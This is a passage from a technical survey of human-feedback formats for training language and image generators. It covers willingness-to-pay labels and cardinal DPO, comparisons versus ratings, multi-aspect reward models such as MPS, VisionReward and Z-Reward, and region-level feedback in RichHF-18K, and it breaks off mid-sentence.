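To test cardinal feedback, Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of pairs of chatbot answers for their CardinalPrefs dataset. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Five annotators placed the better answer on top and typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. This took an estimated 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. For some items, annotators instead gave amounts relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset mixes the two kinds of amount.

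One annotator offered 6.34 for a full answer to a question about data structures when the alternative was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The more formal of two accurate explanations of the nuclear family received an offer of 0.13.

Annotators stated what they would pay but did not actually pay it, which Whitfill and Slocum defend by citing economic research in which stated and real payments did not differ much. They also propose dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, which would cancel out any exaggeration that multiplied all of the amounts by the same factor. Annotators could still distort the data by exaggerating only some kinds of improvement, such as by overstating what they would pay for safer advice. Each training item has an amount from only one annotator, and on a small separate set the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

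The training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), gives each pair its own target. Write $m$ for the normalised amount and $h$, as before, for how much more likely tuning has made an output, on a logarithmic scale. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\beta h(y_w)-\beta h(y_l)-m\big)^2\right].$$

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the chosen and the rejected output, while the CDPO loss is lowest when the gap equals $m$. Suppose an annotator offered $m = 0.1$ for one improvement and $m = 3$ for another. Before training, both gaps are zero, so the DPO loss is 0.69 for both pairs, but the CDPO losses are 0.01 and 9, and CDPO training concentrates on the second pair. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that a reward model trained with the same squared error leads to the best feasible model, provided the data cover every pair of responses and the amounts reflect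 true value.

On held-out pairs, the CDPO model's squared error in predicting willingness to pay was 55.92% lower than the DPO model's. Only the CDPO model had been trained on such labels, so its lower error isn't strong evidence that the amounts contain information. If the amounts were pure noise, a model trained on them with squared error would learn to predict values near their average, and could still beat a model whose gaps had not been fitted to them.

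A smaller experiment avoids this problem by asking annotators which whole model they preferred. The two models differed on only three prompts, so an annotator could compare them directly. The researchers used the same person's choices or amounts to decide how much weight to put on each model. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33% (either answer counts as right if the annotator is indifferent). This is the paper's most direct support for cardinal feedback, but Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which tends to inflate the measured effect.

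They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on artificial labels from a reward model. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. In this test the size of every difference was exactly right, so it indicates what cardinal feedback could achieve if people made no errors. With the amounts that people had actually offered, the results were more modest:

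| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by an AI model's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO did better on substance and worse on style. But both models ranked the preferred answer higher only about half the time. The 55% increase in wins on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot answers, was from a very low base, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for it. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other. The setting of $\beta$ mattered more than the format. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised CDPO's accuracy to 65.0%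 and left DPO's at 50.0%, while raising it to 0.25 lowered both to 34.0%.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of CDPO's labels from the effect of its loss, because both differ from DPO's. A run with the squared-error loss and the same target for every pair would have shown how much the amounts contributed.

### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

A number carries more information than a choice only if people can give it accurately. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the argument that scores must be at least as good as comparisons because anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who either gave a number for each item or chose the larger of two. The researchers then converted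 the numbers into comparisons and counted errors in both groups.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
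| Quality of advertising lines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is the rate at which people disagreed. Direct comparisons were faster and more accurate in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, so the argument for scores fails.

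Comparisons may still not be the better format, because each one carries at most one bit. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately a researcher can estimate the quality of $d$ items from $n$ judgements in each format. If scores have random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the best achievable average squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. With 20 items, 1,000 scores and a standard deviation of 1 point, this is 0.02. For comparisons with random error $\sigma_o$, the best achievable error is $d\sigma_o^2/n$ multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise.

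Both errors therefore shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so which format is better depends on the noise in each kind of judgement and not on the budget. The theorem doesn't locate the threshold precisely, because its upper bound on the factor for comparisons is at least 400,000 times its lower bound. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. It also defines a format in which people state the numerical difference between two items. Willingness to pay is feedback of this kind, because people give a number while comparing two outputs.

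The 2014 paper recommends collecting a few judgements in both formats on items with known answers and measuring the noise. The researchers did something similar for three tasks, using five people per format. Comparisons gave much better estimates of distances, with a squared error of 0.168 against 0.330 for scores, and somewhat better estimates of pitch. Scores did slightly better for spelling mistakes, at 0.350 against 0.358, but that difference is well within the variation between runs.

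Judgments of beauty can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers who study images have to measure how well judges agree. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them and by comparing them, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. The experts used the 1-to-5 rating scale very differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts agreed more closely when their rankings were built from comparisons than from ratings, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

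Part of this advantage comes from the number of judgements. For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, and the comparisons took about 108 hours in total, against 7 for the ratings. Comparing was still more consistent per judgement. When Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons of the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs, against 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Depending on the expert, between 0.10% and 4.47% of sets of three paintings violated transitivity, which suggests that preference cycles within one person's judgements are uncommon in this domain.

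Comparisons alone don't show whether the best painting in a set is excellent or merely the least bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined them with ratings. They fixed the scale using a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used comparisons to order the rest. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without the fixed paintings.

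Agreement can also arise for bad reasons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI systems as judges, reports that side-by-side judging magnifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. If people do the same, consistent comparisons may reflect differences that hardly matter. Measuring willingness to pay should correct this.

### Whether ratings and rankings agree

The output with the higher rating doesn't always win a direct comparison, which suggests that ratings and comparisons measure different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. The study independently collected ratings from 1 to 7 and choices between two answers, with "equal" allowed. For 500 pairs that people judged, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

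That figure exaggerates the conflict, since the formats named opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45.0%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Ties were especially common in the ratings, because people gave many answers the top mark.

The disagreement between formats is also about as large as the disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one annotator's choices and the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. Applying the same rule to ratings and choices gives 63.1%. Much of the inconsistency could therefore be noise, especially as the pairs on which the formats disagreed were closer in quality.

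Some of the disagreement between comparisons and ratings seems to come from the feedback format. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but those who rated the answers penalised the denser one for its density and for not following the instructions.

The evaluation format also affected which training method seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. An evaluation can therefore favour training data in its own format, as in the CardinalPrefs test that measured results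 by willingness to pay.

### Training on lists of images

Image researchers have mostly used reward models, rather than annotators, to estimate how much better one image is than another. For example, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) introduces Diffusion LAIR, a training method that uses all the images for a prompt together. Wang and colleagues grouped the images in Pick-a-Pic by prompt, into lists of up to 30, and scored every image with PickScore. PickScore learned from pairwise choices, so Whitfill and Slocum's objection to inferring the strength of a preference from its frequency applies to these scores too.

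The method converts the scores $r_i$ of the $N$ images for a prompt into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}.$$

The fraction is the image's share of the total after exponentiation, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the best image dominates. Subtracting the equal share $1/N$ makes the weights add up to zero. If three images score 2, 1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 1, their weights are about 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24, so training favours the first image and disfavours the other two. If the scores are instead 2, 1.9 and 0, the weights are about 0.16, 0.11 and −0.27, so training also favours the second image. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a method that used only the ranking would treat them the same.

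Training then adjusts $s_i$, the amount by which the tuned model removes noise from image $i$ better than the original model does:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2.$$

The first term rewards improvement on images with positive weights, and the second penalises large changes. For each image, the loss is lowest at $s_i = N w_i/(2\lambda)$, a finite target proportional to the image's weight. If all the images for a prompt have similar scores, their weights are close to zero and the prompt has little influence. This gives the method a limited way to prioritise some prompts over others, which the impossibility theorem requires.

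Wang and colleagues tested how much the size of the differences contributes by removing information from the scores. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the full scores, on equally spaced scores that preserve only the ranking, and on the identity of the best image alone. Two reward models then scored the new images:

| Information used in training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.243 | 0.165 |
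| Ranking only | 21.726 | 0.579 |
| Best image only | 21.935 | 0.780 |
| Full scores | 21.992 | 0.811 |

Knowing only which image was best gave about 95% of the gain in ImageReward, so the sizes of the differences added little. Using a ranking did worse, even though a ranking also identifies the best image. The difference must come from how the method turns the ranking's equally spaced scores into weights, so the comparison tests the weighting as much as the information in the feedback.

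Longer lists didn't help much either. On 100 prompts, increasing the maximum length from 2 to 30 images raised PickScore from 21.886 to 21.950 and ImageReward from 0.718 to 0.748. The full method did improve on Diffusion-DPO in GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear, scoring 51.4% against 43.3%. People did not judge any of the images, and the training scores came from PickScore, which was also one of the measures of success.

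## Separate scores for separate qualities

An annotator who offers 40 cents to swap image A for image B doesn't record what makes image B better. In multi-aspect feedback, the annotator judges several qualities of the same output and records a result for each. An *aspect* is a quality rated on a scale, such as aesthetics or match with the prompt. An *attribute* is a named merit or fault that an output either has or lacks, such as a malformed hand. A plausibility score of 3 for image B shows that something in it looks wrong but doesn't identify the hand as the problem.

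Annotators often give an overall score as well. They judge it separately, so it need not equal any average of the aspect scores.

### Choosing and describing the aspects

Researchers choose the aspects by hand, usually with particular faults in mind. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers aesthetics, detail quality, match with the prompt and an overall assessment. RichHF-18K, a dataset best known for its marked regions, also has four scores per image. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) uses match with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Specialised tasks need other aspects. For face retouching, *BeautyGRPO* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses skin smoothing, blemish removal, texture, clarity and preservation of the person's identity. Some of these conflict, since smoothing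 the skin can erase its natural texture.

The boundaries between aspects are often unclear. In their instructions, Zhang and colleagues list clarity under aesthetics and blur under detail quality, so a blurred picture can lose points on both.

Jin and colleagues tried not to rely on vague words such as "minor" and "major". For each aspect, their guidelines describe the errors that lead to each of five scores. A 4 means one or two subtle defects, and a 3 means more noticeable ones. Each score comes with 15 to 20 example images, and annotators look for the examples closest to the image they are scoring. They then compare images with the same prompt and score, and move them up or down by half a point if they can tell them apart. This procedure uses scores to set the scale and comparisons to make finer distinctions, much as Zhao and colleagues did with Chinese paintings. The example images alone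 would take up more than 300,000 tokens of a reward model's input, so the reward model doesn't receive the guidelines and has to learn the standard from the scores.

### When one aspect colours another

Annotators asked for separate scores may not judge each quality separately. An annotator who finds an image beautiful may also overrate how well it matches the prompt. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, in which a general impression or one striking quality influences the judgement of other qualities. If the effect were complete, scores for several qualities would contain no more information than a single score.

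Aspect scores can correlate without a halo effect. The aspects may be correlated in the images themselves, because a better generator usually draws better hands and follows the prompt more closely. Overlapping definitions also increase the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues write that not all their aspects are strongly correlated, but they don't give the correlations. Their accuracy tests allow an indirect estimate. An aesthetic predictor that used only the images, not the prompt, picked the one annotators had marked higher for match with the prompt 69.4% of the time. If match were unrelated to looks, it should have done no better than chance. CLIP, which measures match, predicted the aesthetic judgement 68.1% of the time. Detail quality was more distinct, as the aesthetic predictor predicted that judgement 60.3% of the time and CLIP 61.7%. Four fifths of the pairs came from two different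 generators, so the overlap may largely reflect the difference between strong and weak generators.

Comparing annotators would help isolate the halo effect. Suppose one person's aesthetic marks have a correlation of 0.6 with their own detail marks, but only 0.4 with another person's detail marks. If both people rated the same images, the extra correlation must come from the annotator. Some of it could be general leniency, which researchers can remove by subtracting each annotator's average. Three people rated every pair in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, so the raw ratings would permit this test, but the published results use the average of the three.

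Yang and colleagues had AI models score each pair of retouched faces on the five aspects first. People then audited those scores, and senior experts settled disagreements. This is cheaper than scoring from scratch, but the annotators may anchor on the scores they are checking.

### The Multi-dimensional Preference Score

Zhang and colleagues built the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), a reward model that gives an image a separate score for each aspect, such as detail. They used nine generators to make 607,541 images from 66,389 prompts, then combined the images into 918,315 pairs. Annotators rated both images in a pair from 1 to 5 on each aspect. The researchers then reduced these ratings to a win, a loss or a tie on each aspect, which discarded the size of the differences. A pair rated 5 and 1 for detail counts the same as a pair rated 4 and 3.

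MPS applies the Bradley–Terry model to each aspect separately and represents each aspect with a short list of words. The list for how well the image matches the prompt is "quantity, attributes, position, number, location", and the list for aesthetics includes "light", "color" and "tone". The network estimates how closely each word of the prompt is related to the list, and a mask hides the words below a threshold. The network then relates the parts of the image to the remaining words and computes the score. A short prompt such as "a man jumping into a river" may have no words about light or colour, so the network also receives a summary of the whole prompt.

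The aspect enters the calculation only through the mask, so without it the network gives an image a single score for all aspects. Zhang and colleagues tested this version and trained four separate copies of the full network, each on one aspect. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test pairs on which each version agreed with the annotators.

| Version | Overall | Aesthetics | Match | Detail |
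|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no mask | 74.11 | 71.83 | 73.02 | 58.79 |
| Four networks, one aspect each | 73.51 | 80.54 | 79.68 | 76.81 |
| MPS | 74.24 | 83.86 | 83.87 | 85.18 |

The aspect labels added very little to predictions of overall preference. MPS was 0.73 points more accurate than the same network trained on overall judgements alone, and each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The labels mainly helped predict the aspects themselves. A single overall score predicted preferences on detail only slightly better than chance, while MPS was right 85% of the time. Training on all the aspects together also worked better than training on each one separately, perhaps because the joint model learned from four times as many labels.

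The comparison with older scoring models is less trustworthy. The paper reports accuracies for HPSv2 and its predecessor HPS that differ by no more than 0.01 points on any of the four measures, which is unlikely for two different models.

### VisionReward's yes/no questions

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the aspects much more finely. For images, it uses five broad aspects: match with the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. It splits these into 18 narrower aspects and then into 61 yes/no questions.

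Most of the yes-or-no questions encode a position on a scale, though they resemble attributes. For hands, annotators choose between perfect, mostly correct, minor errors, obvious errors, serious errors and no hands. If an annotator marks the hands in an image as having obvious errors, the answer is no to whether they are perfect, whether they are essentially correct and whether they avoid obvious errors, but yes to whether they avoid serious errors.

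A specialist company trained and tested the annotators, and the guidelines gave more than ten examples for each judgement. The process produced about 3 million answers for 48,000 images. Annotators agreed on 89.3% of the yes/no answers, but this measure is lenient. If one annotator calls an image "clear" and another calls it "very clear", they still agree on three of the four questions about clarity.

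Xu and colleagues trained a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and replies in text, to answer the questions. The reward is a weighted count of the questions answered "yes":

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i\,x_i, \qquad x_i = 1 \text{ for yes and } 0 \text{ for no}.$$

The logistic regression described earlier learns the weights from people's choices between images, using yes/no answers in place of marks. With 200 pairs, the reward predicted 77.6% of choices in the HPSv2 test set. With 4,000 pairs it predicted 81.3%, and 8,000 pairs brought no further improvement. The method can therefore work with few overall choices if it has many detailed judgements, though collecting 3 million answers is expensive.

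The regression also produced negative weights for some qualities that people like, because the answers are correlated with each other. Suppose clear images nearly always have refined details too. Weights of 2 and −1 for the two questions then predict almost the same choices as weights of 1 and 0, or of 0.5 and 0.5. Xu and colleagues set negative weights to zero during fitting. The correlation also makes the individual weights a poor guide to how much people care about each quality, although Xu and colleagues present them as a way to interpret people's preferences.

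When fitted on all 44,000 pairs, VisionReward agreed with 81.7% of choices in the HPSv2 test set. HPSv2, which was trained on choices from the same dataset, agreed with 83.3%. On 500 new pairs made with Stable Diffusion XL, a generator from 2023, VisionReward scored 59.5%, PickScore 57.6%, HPSv2 55.6% and MPS 50.7%. The sampling error is about 2 points, so VisionReward's lead over PickScore may be chance. MPS did no better than random guessing, even though its training data included images from that generator. VisionReward's lead was larger on six-second videos, where it used a separate set of 64 questions and scored 72.1%, compared with 62.5% for the best of the other models.

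Only one of the 61 image questions is about whether the image matches the prompt, and an existing program called VQAScore, rather than the trained network, answers it. Image A's missing jump would therefore affect only one answer, while image B's hand would affect several. Which image ranks higher depends on how much weight each answer gets.

### Combining the scores

Most training methods need one reward per image, so developers have to choose a rule for combining the scores. The simplest is a fixed weighted sum. For example, if image A is marked 2 for match and 5 for plausibility, and image B is marked 5 and 3, equal weights of 0.5 give image A 3.5 and image B 4.0. Changing the weights to 0.3 for match and 0.7 for plausibility gives image A 4.1 and image B 3.6. If these two images formed a group in GRPO, the generator would learn to make pictures like image B under the first weighting and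 like image A under the second. The ranking reverses when the weight on match crosses 0.4, and developers can't tell from the marks which side of 0.4 is right.

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so it also matters whether developers add up the marks before or after standardising. If they add them up first, with equal weights, image B gets +1 and image A gets −1. If they standardise each aspect first, image B gets +1 for match and −1 for plausibility, and image A gets the reverse. Both totals are then zero, and the generator learns nothing from the pair, because standardising each aspect gives a two-point gap in plausibility the same influence as a three-point gap in match.

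A weighted sum has a further problem if the rewards are on different scales. Typical PickScore values are around 22 and HPSv2 values around 0.28. In Xu and colleagues' image experiments, training on HPSv2 preferences raised PickScore by 0.33 and HPSv2 by 0.010. In an unweighted sum, the PickScore improvement would count 33 times as much as the HPSv2 improvement.

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), or CaPO, addresses this by converting each reward into an approximate win rate against the original generator. For example, an image might beat 80% of the original generator's images on aesthetics and 60% on match. The generator then learns to reproduce the difference between two images' calibrated rewards, which gives each pair a finite target, as in CDPO. But a win rate is a frequency, so Whitfill and Slocum's objection to inferring importance from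 frequency still applies. Calibration puts the rewards on the same scale but doesn't show how much each aspect should matter.

Pareto methods try to avoid choosing weights. One image *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. Images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier. Image A dominates the earlier image E, marked (1, 4), but neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the frontier. According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), Parrot (Lee et al., 2024) selects samples that dominate across all rewards and uses them for reinforcement learning. Parrot also trains a network that expands the prompts. CaPO uses the frontier to help choose its training pairs. *POCA* (2026) sorts images into Pareto sets to remove ambiguous signals when training generators to render text.

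VisionReward uses a similar rule to select training pairs for DPO. It keeps a pair only if the winner is at least as good as the loser on every broad aspect. Images A and B would not form a pair, so the generator would receive no information about how to weigh a missing jump against a malformed hand.

This rule could discard most pairs as the number of aspects grows. If five aspects were unrelated and had no ties, one image would dominate the other in only about 6% of pairs. Xu and colleagues made eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, which gives about 1.77 million possible pairs, and kept 760,000 of them, or 43%. The scores for different aspects must therefore be strongly correlated or often tied, as they would be if both images were equally safe.

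Other systems count each reward model's preference as a vote. BalancedPO, a 2025 method also described in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, labels the image that most reward models prefer as the winner. This solves the problem of scale but ignores how much the scores differ. It can also produce cycles, just as a vote among three annotators can.

A more radical solution is to condition the generator on the weights given to each aspect. During training, the program draws new weights for each prompt, gives them to the generator along with the prompt, and uses the same weights to compute the reward. A user could then ask for a more faithful picture of the jump or a more plausible one, and the developer would not need to fix the trade-off in advance. MPS is related, but it conditions the reward model rather than the generator. *ParetoSlider* (2026) aims to let users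 of diffusion models adjust the trade-off between rewards continuously.

### Z-Reward and Qwen-Image-2.0

Recent image generators routinely use several reward models. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) combines one for aesthetics with one for how well the image matches the prompt. Z-Reward and Qwen-Image-2.0 are more elaborate examples.

Z-Reward predicts a probability for every possible score on each of its four aspects. Suppose it gives image B a 20% chance of a 3.5 for aesthetics, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 4.5. The reward is the weighted average, 4.05. A model that outputs its score as text might give a "4" to images worth 3.8 and 4.2, hiding the difference. The probabilities describe the model's uncertainty and don't directly measure disagreement between people, because most training images have only one final score per aspect.

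A "teacher" model with 27 billion parameters writes out its reasoning and then predicts the scores. Its training rewards scores close to the annotator's and penalises errors in the gap between two images' scores. If annotators gave two images a 4 and a 3.5, the teacher should predict a gap of 0.5. But the Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling if the gap grew to 2. When Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a Bradley–Terry objective in *Think Before You Score* to train a reward model that gives individual scores, the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale.

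A smaller "student" with 9 billion parameters then learns to predict the teacher's probabilities without writing out its reasoning. It needs one output token, compared with about 750 for a model of the same size using the teacher's method. Its reward can also be backpropagated into an image generator.

| Model and training | Correct order | Correct order, gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 27B, no training | 74.4% | 95.4% |
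| 27B, ordinary training on scores | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| 27B, Z-Reward teacher | 89.6% | 98.9% |
| 9B, ordinary training on scores | 74.6% | 84.0% |
| 9B, Z-Reward student | 88.6% | 98.0% |

These figures measure agreement with the order of human scores on Alibaba's own test set, so they are not comparable with the accuracies of MPS or VisionReward. Most of the 27B model's improvement was on pairs that annotators had scored within half a point of each other.

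To train a generator, Jin and colleagues combine the four average scores using a function they describe only as dependent on the task, then backpropagate the result by a method similar to ReFL. All four scores rose over 10,000 training steps, with realism and aesthetics rising faster at first than match and plausibility. Professional annotators then compared the trained generator's images for 400 prompts with images from the same generator before this training. The share of prompts on which the new image was better was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which it was worse. This is good evidence that the reward improves images, but it doesn't show that scoring aspects separately was responsible, because Jin and colleagues didn't train a generator on a single overall score for comparison. The annotators also judged whole images, so their verdicts don't show whether all four aspects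 improved.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes five reward models, each trained on its own set of human preferences. Three are for new images and cover aesthetics, match with the prompt and portraits. The other two are for editing and check that the generator followed the instruction and left the rest of the image unchanged. Collecting separate data for each aspect may weaken the halo effect, though an annotator asked only about match can still be swayed by a beautiful picture. The developers put the reward models on comparable scales and adjust their weights during training to keep any one aspect from dominating. The report shows example images from before and after this stage but doesn't compare the method with fixed weights or a single reward, so the benefit of the separate models is unknown.

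### What reaches the generator

In most of these systems, the separate scores disappear before they reach the generator.

| System | Annotators record | Generator's training uses |
|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | Options on 18 scales | Pairs in which the winner is no worse on any broad aspect |
| Z-Reward | Four scores in half-point steps | One combined reward |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Separate preferences for each aspect | Rewards combined with changing weights |
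| BeautyGRPO | Judgements of pairs on five aspects | A reward model that reasons about the aspects and gives one verdict |

A fixed weighted sum is a scalar reward, so a generator trained on it receives the same signal as from an overall score with the same value. Separate scores can still help. They may make the sum more accurate, and developers can use them to see which aspect is getting worse and can change the weights without collecting new data. VisionReward's rule preserves more of the scores' structure by removing pairs that involve a trade-off, but each remaining pair has only a winner and a loser.

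Using several rewards should make some kinds of reward hacking harder. An aesthetic reward, for example, would probably penalise the missing backgrounds that Liang and colleagues found. But a generator can still raise the total reward by improving the easiest aspect at the expense of the others.

Xu and colleagues observed this when they trained the video generator CogVideoX-5B with DPO, once on pairs chosen by total reward and once on pairs that also satisfied the rule about every aspect. The table shows some of VisionReward's scores. Preservation means, roughly, that things keep their shape.

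| Training | Match | Motion | Preservation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Pairs chosen by total | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| Winner no worse on any aspect | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

Choosing pairs by total score improved preservation but reduced motion by more than a third, perhaps because things that hardly move are easier to keep in shape. Only 28% of those pairs involved a trade-off between aspects, so a minority of the data may have caused the shift. Under the stricter rule, motion fell less but still ended below its original level, so excluding trade-offs from the pairs doesn't prevent them in the trained generator. Applying the rule to the narrower aspects or to individual questions gave lower total scores, 4.539 and 4.514 respectively.

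VisionReward both selected the training pairs and scored the results, so this experiment cannot detect hacking that VisionReward misses. Z-Reward predicts all four scores with one network, so an image that exploits a flaw in that network could raise several scores at once. Reward models trained separately, like Qwen-Image-2.0's, may share fewer flaws. None of these reward models will detect the loss of a quality that nobody chose to score, such as variety between images.

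## Marking the flawed regions, words and passages

Image B's plausibility score of 3 applies to the whole picture, though only the man's hand is malformed. *Located feedback* is a judgement that an annotator attaches to one part of an output or its prompt, such as a region of an image, a word of the prompt or a passage of text. Researchers collect it to help with *credit assignment*, working out how much each part of an output contributed to the overall verdict.

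Standard GRPO gives every part of an image the same credit, so, like Diffusion-DPO, it reinforces a winning image's flaws along with its merits. Correcting a flaw such as a malformed hand then depends on other images, possibly many, and won't happen at all if the reward model can't detect the flaw. A reward model could learn from marks what a malformed hand looks like, and a generator could learn from a single marked image that the jump is good and the hand is bad.

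### The RichHF-18K dataset

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected feedback on where flaws appear in about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, also covers mismatches with the prompt, whereas an earlier dataset marked only regions with visual faults. They chose mostly photorealistic images and used an AI system to balance the mix of people, animals, objects and scenes.

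An annotator first clicks on every place in the image that looks implausible or doesn't match the prompt. Each click marks a disc with a radius of 1/20 of the image's height, so it covers about 0.8% of a square image. Liang and colleagues chose clicks over boxes because clicks were much faster. The annotator then clicks on the words of the prompt that the image doesn't show correctly. Finally, the annotator gives the image four scores on a five-point scale, for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

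Liang and colleagues give an example of a mismatch in which the prompt is "a man jumping into a river" but the image shows the man standing. Under their rules for wrong actions, the annotator of image A would click on the word "jumping" and on the man. The annotator of image B would click on the hand. These clicks would record both of the reasons that a score or a choice leaves out. The format works less well for things that are absent. If the picture contained no man, the annotator would have no region to mark and would click only on the word "man".

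The 27 trained annotators spent about 3,000 hours on the work. Three of them judged each image, and each annotation took a little over three minutes on average. The researchers averaged the scores and took a majority vote on each word. They drew a disc around each click to make a map for each annotator, then averaged the three maps into a *heatmap*. If two of the three annotators clicked on a hand, the heatmap has a value of 2/3 there.

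The three annotators gave identical scores in about 25% of cases, and their scores differed by no more than one point in about 85%. Since most scores lie near the middle of the scale, some of this agreement would occur by chance. Liang and colleagues report no agreement figures for the regions or the words, so the reliability of the dataset's most distinctive feedback is unknown. They noticed that annotators marked more faces and hands than necessary, and gave them frequent feedback to correct this.

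### Predicting the marks

Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict all of this feedback for new images. One network turns the image into a grid of numerical descriptions, and another combines these with the words of the prompt, so that each part of the image can affect how the model interprets each word, and vice versa. Of three smaller networks that follow, one expands the grid into a heatmap, another reduces it to a score, and the third repeats the prompt with a tag on each word that doesn't match the image. A short instruction at the start of the prompt, such as "implausibility heatmap", selects the type of heatmap or score. Training minimises the squared error of the heatmaps and scores, plus a standard language-model loss for the tagged prompt.

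The model predicted implausible regions moderately well. On images where annotators had marked something, its heatmaps had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ones, compared with 0.51 for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, which the researchers trained for the same task. For regions that didn't match the prompt, the correlation was only 0.21. Liang and colleagues suggest that these regions are less clearly defined, which makes the marks noisier. Annotators had marked about 61% of the words that the model tagged, but the model found only 34% of the words that they marked, so it would often miss a word like "jumping".

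### PickScore and plausibility

Liang and colleagues also tested how well several models predict the human scores. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human score on about 1,000 test images.

| Model | Trained on RichHF-18K | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | No | 0.010 | 0.131 | 0.346 |
| CLIP | Yes | 0.390 | 0.357 | 0.398 |
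| ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.495 | 0.370 | 0.108 |
| Liang and colleagues' model | Yes | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0.474 |

The gap between 0.01 and 0.69 is weaker evidence than it looks that pairwise choices fail to capture plausibility. PickScore learned from choices between images for the same prompt, so its rewards contain an unknown constant for each prompt, but the test compares images across prompts. A reward could order the images for every prompt correctly and still have a low correlation across the whole set.

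The other columns limit how much this can explain. Suppose the constants are unrelated to the human scores. They then act as added noise, which shrinks all of PickScore's correlations by the same factor $k$:

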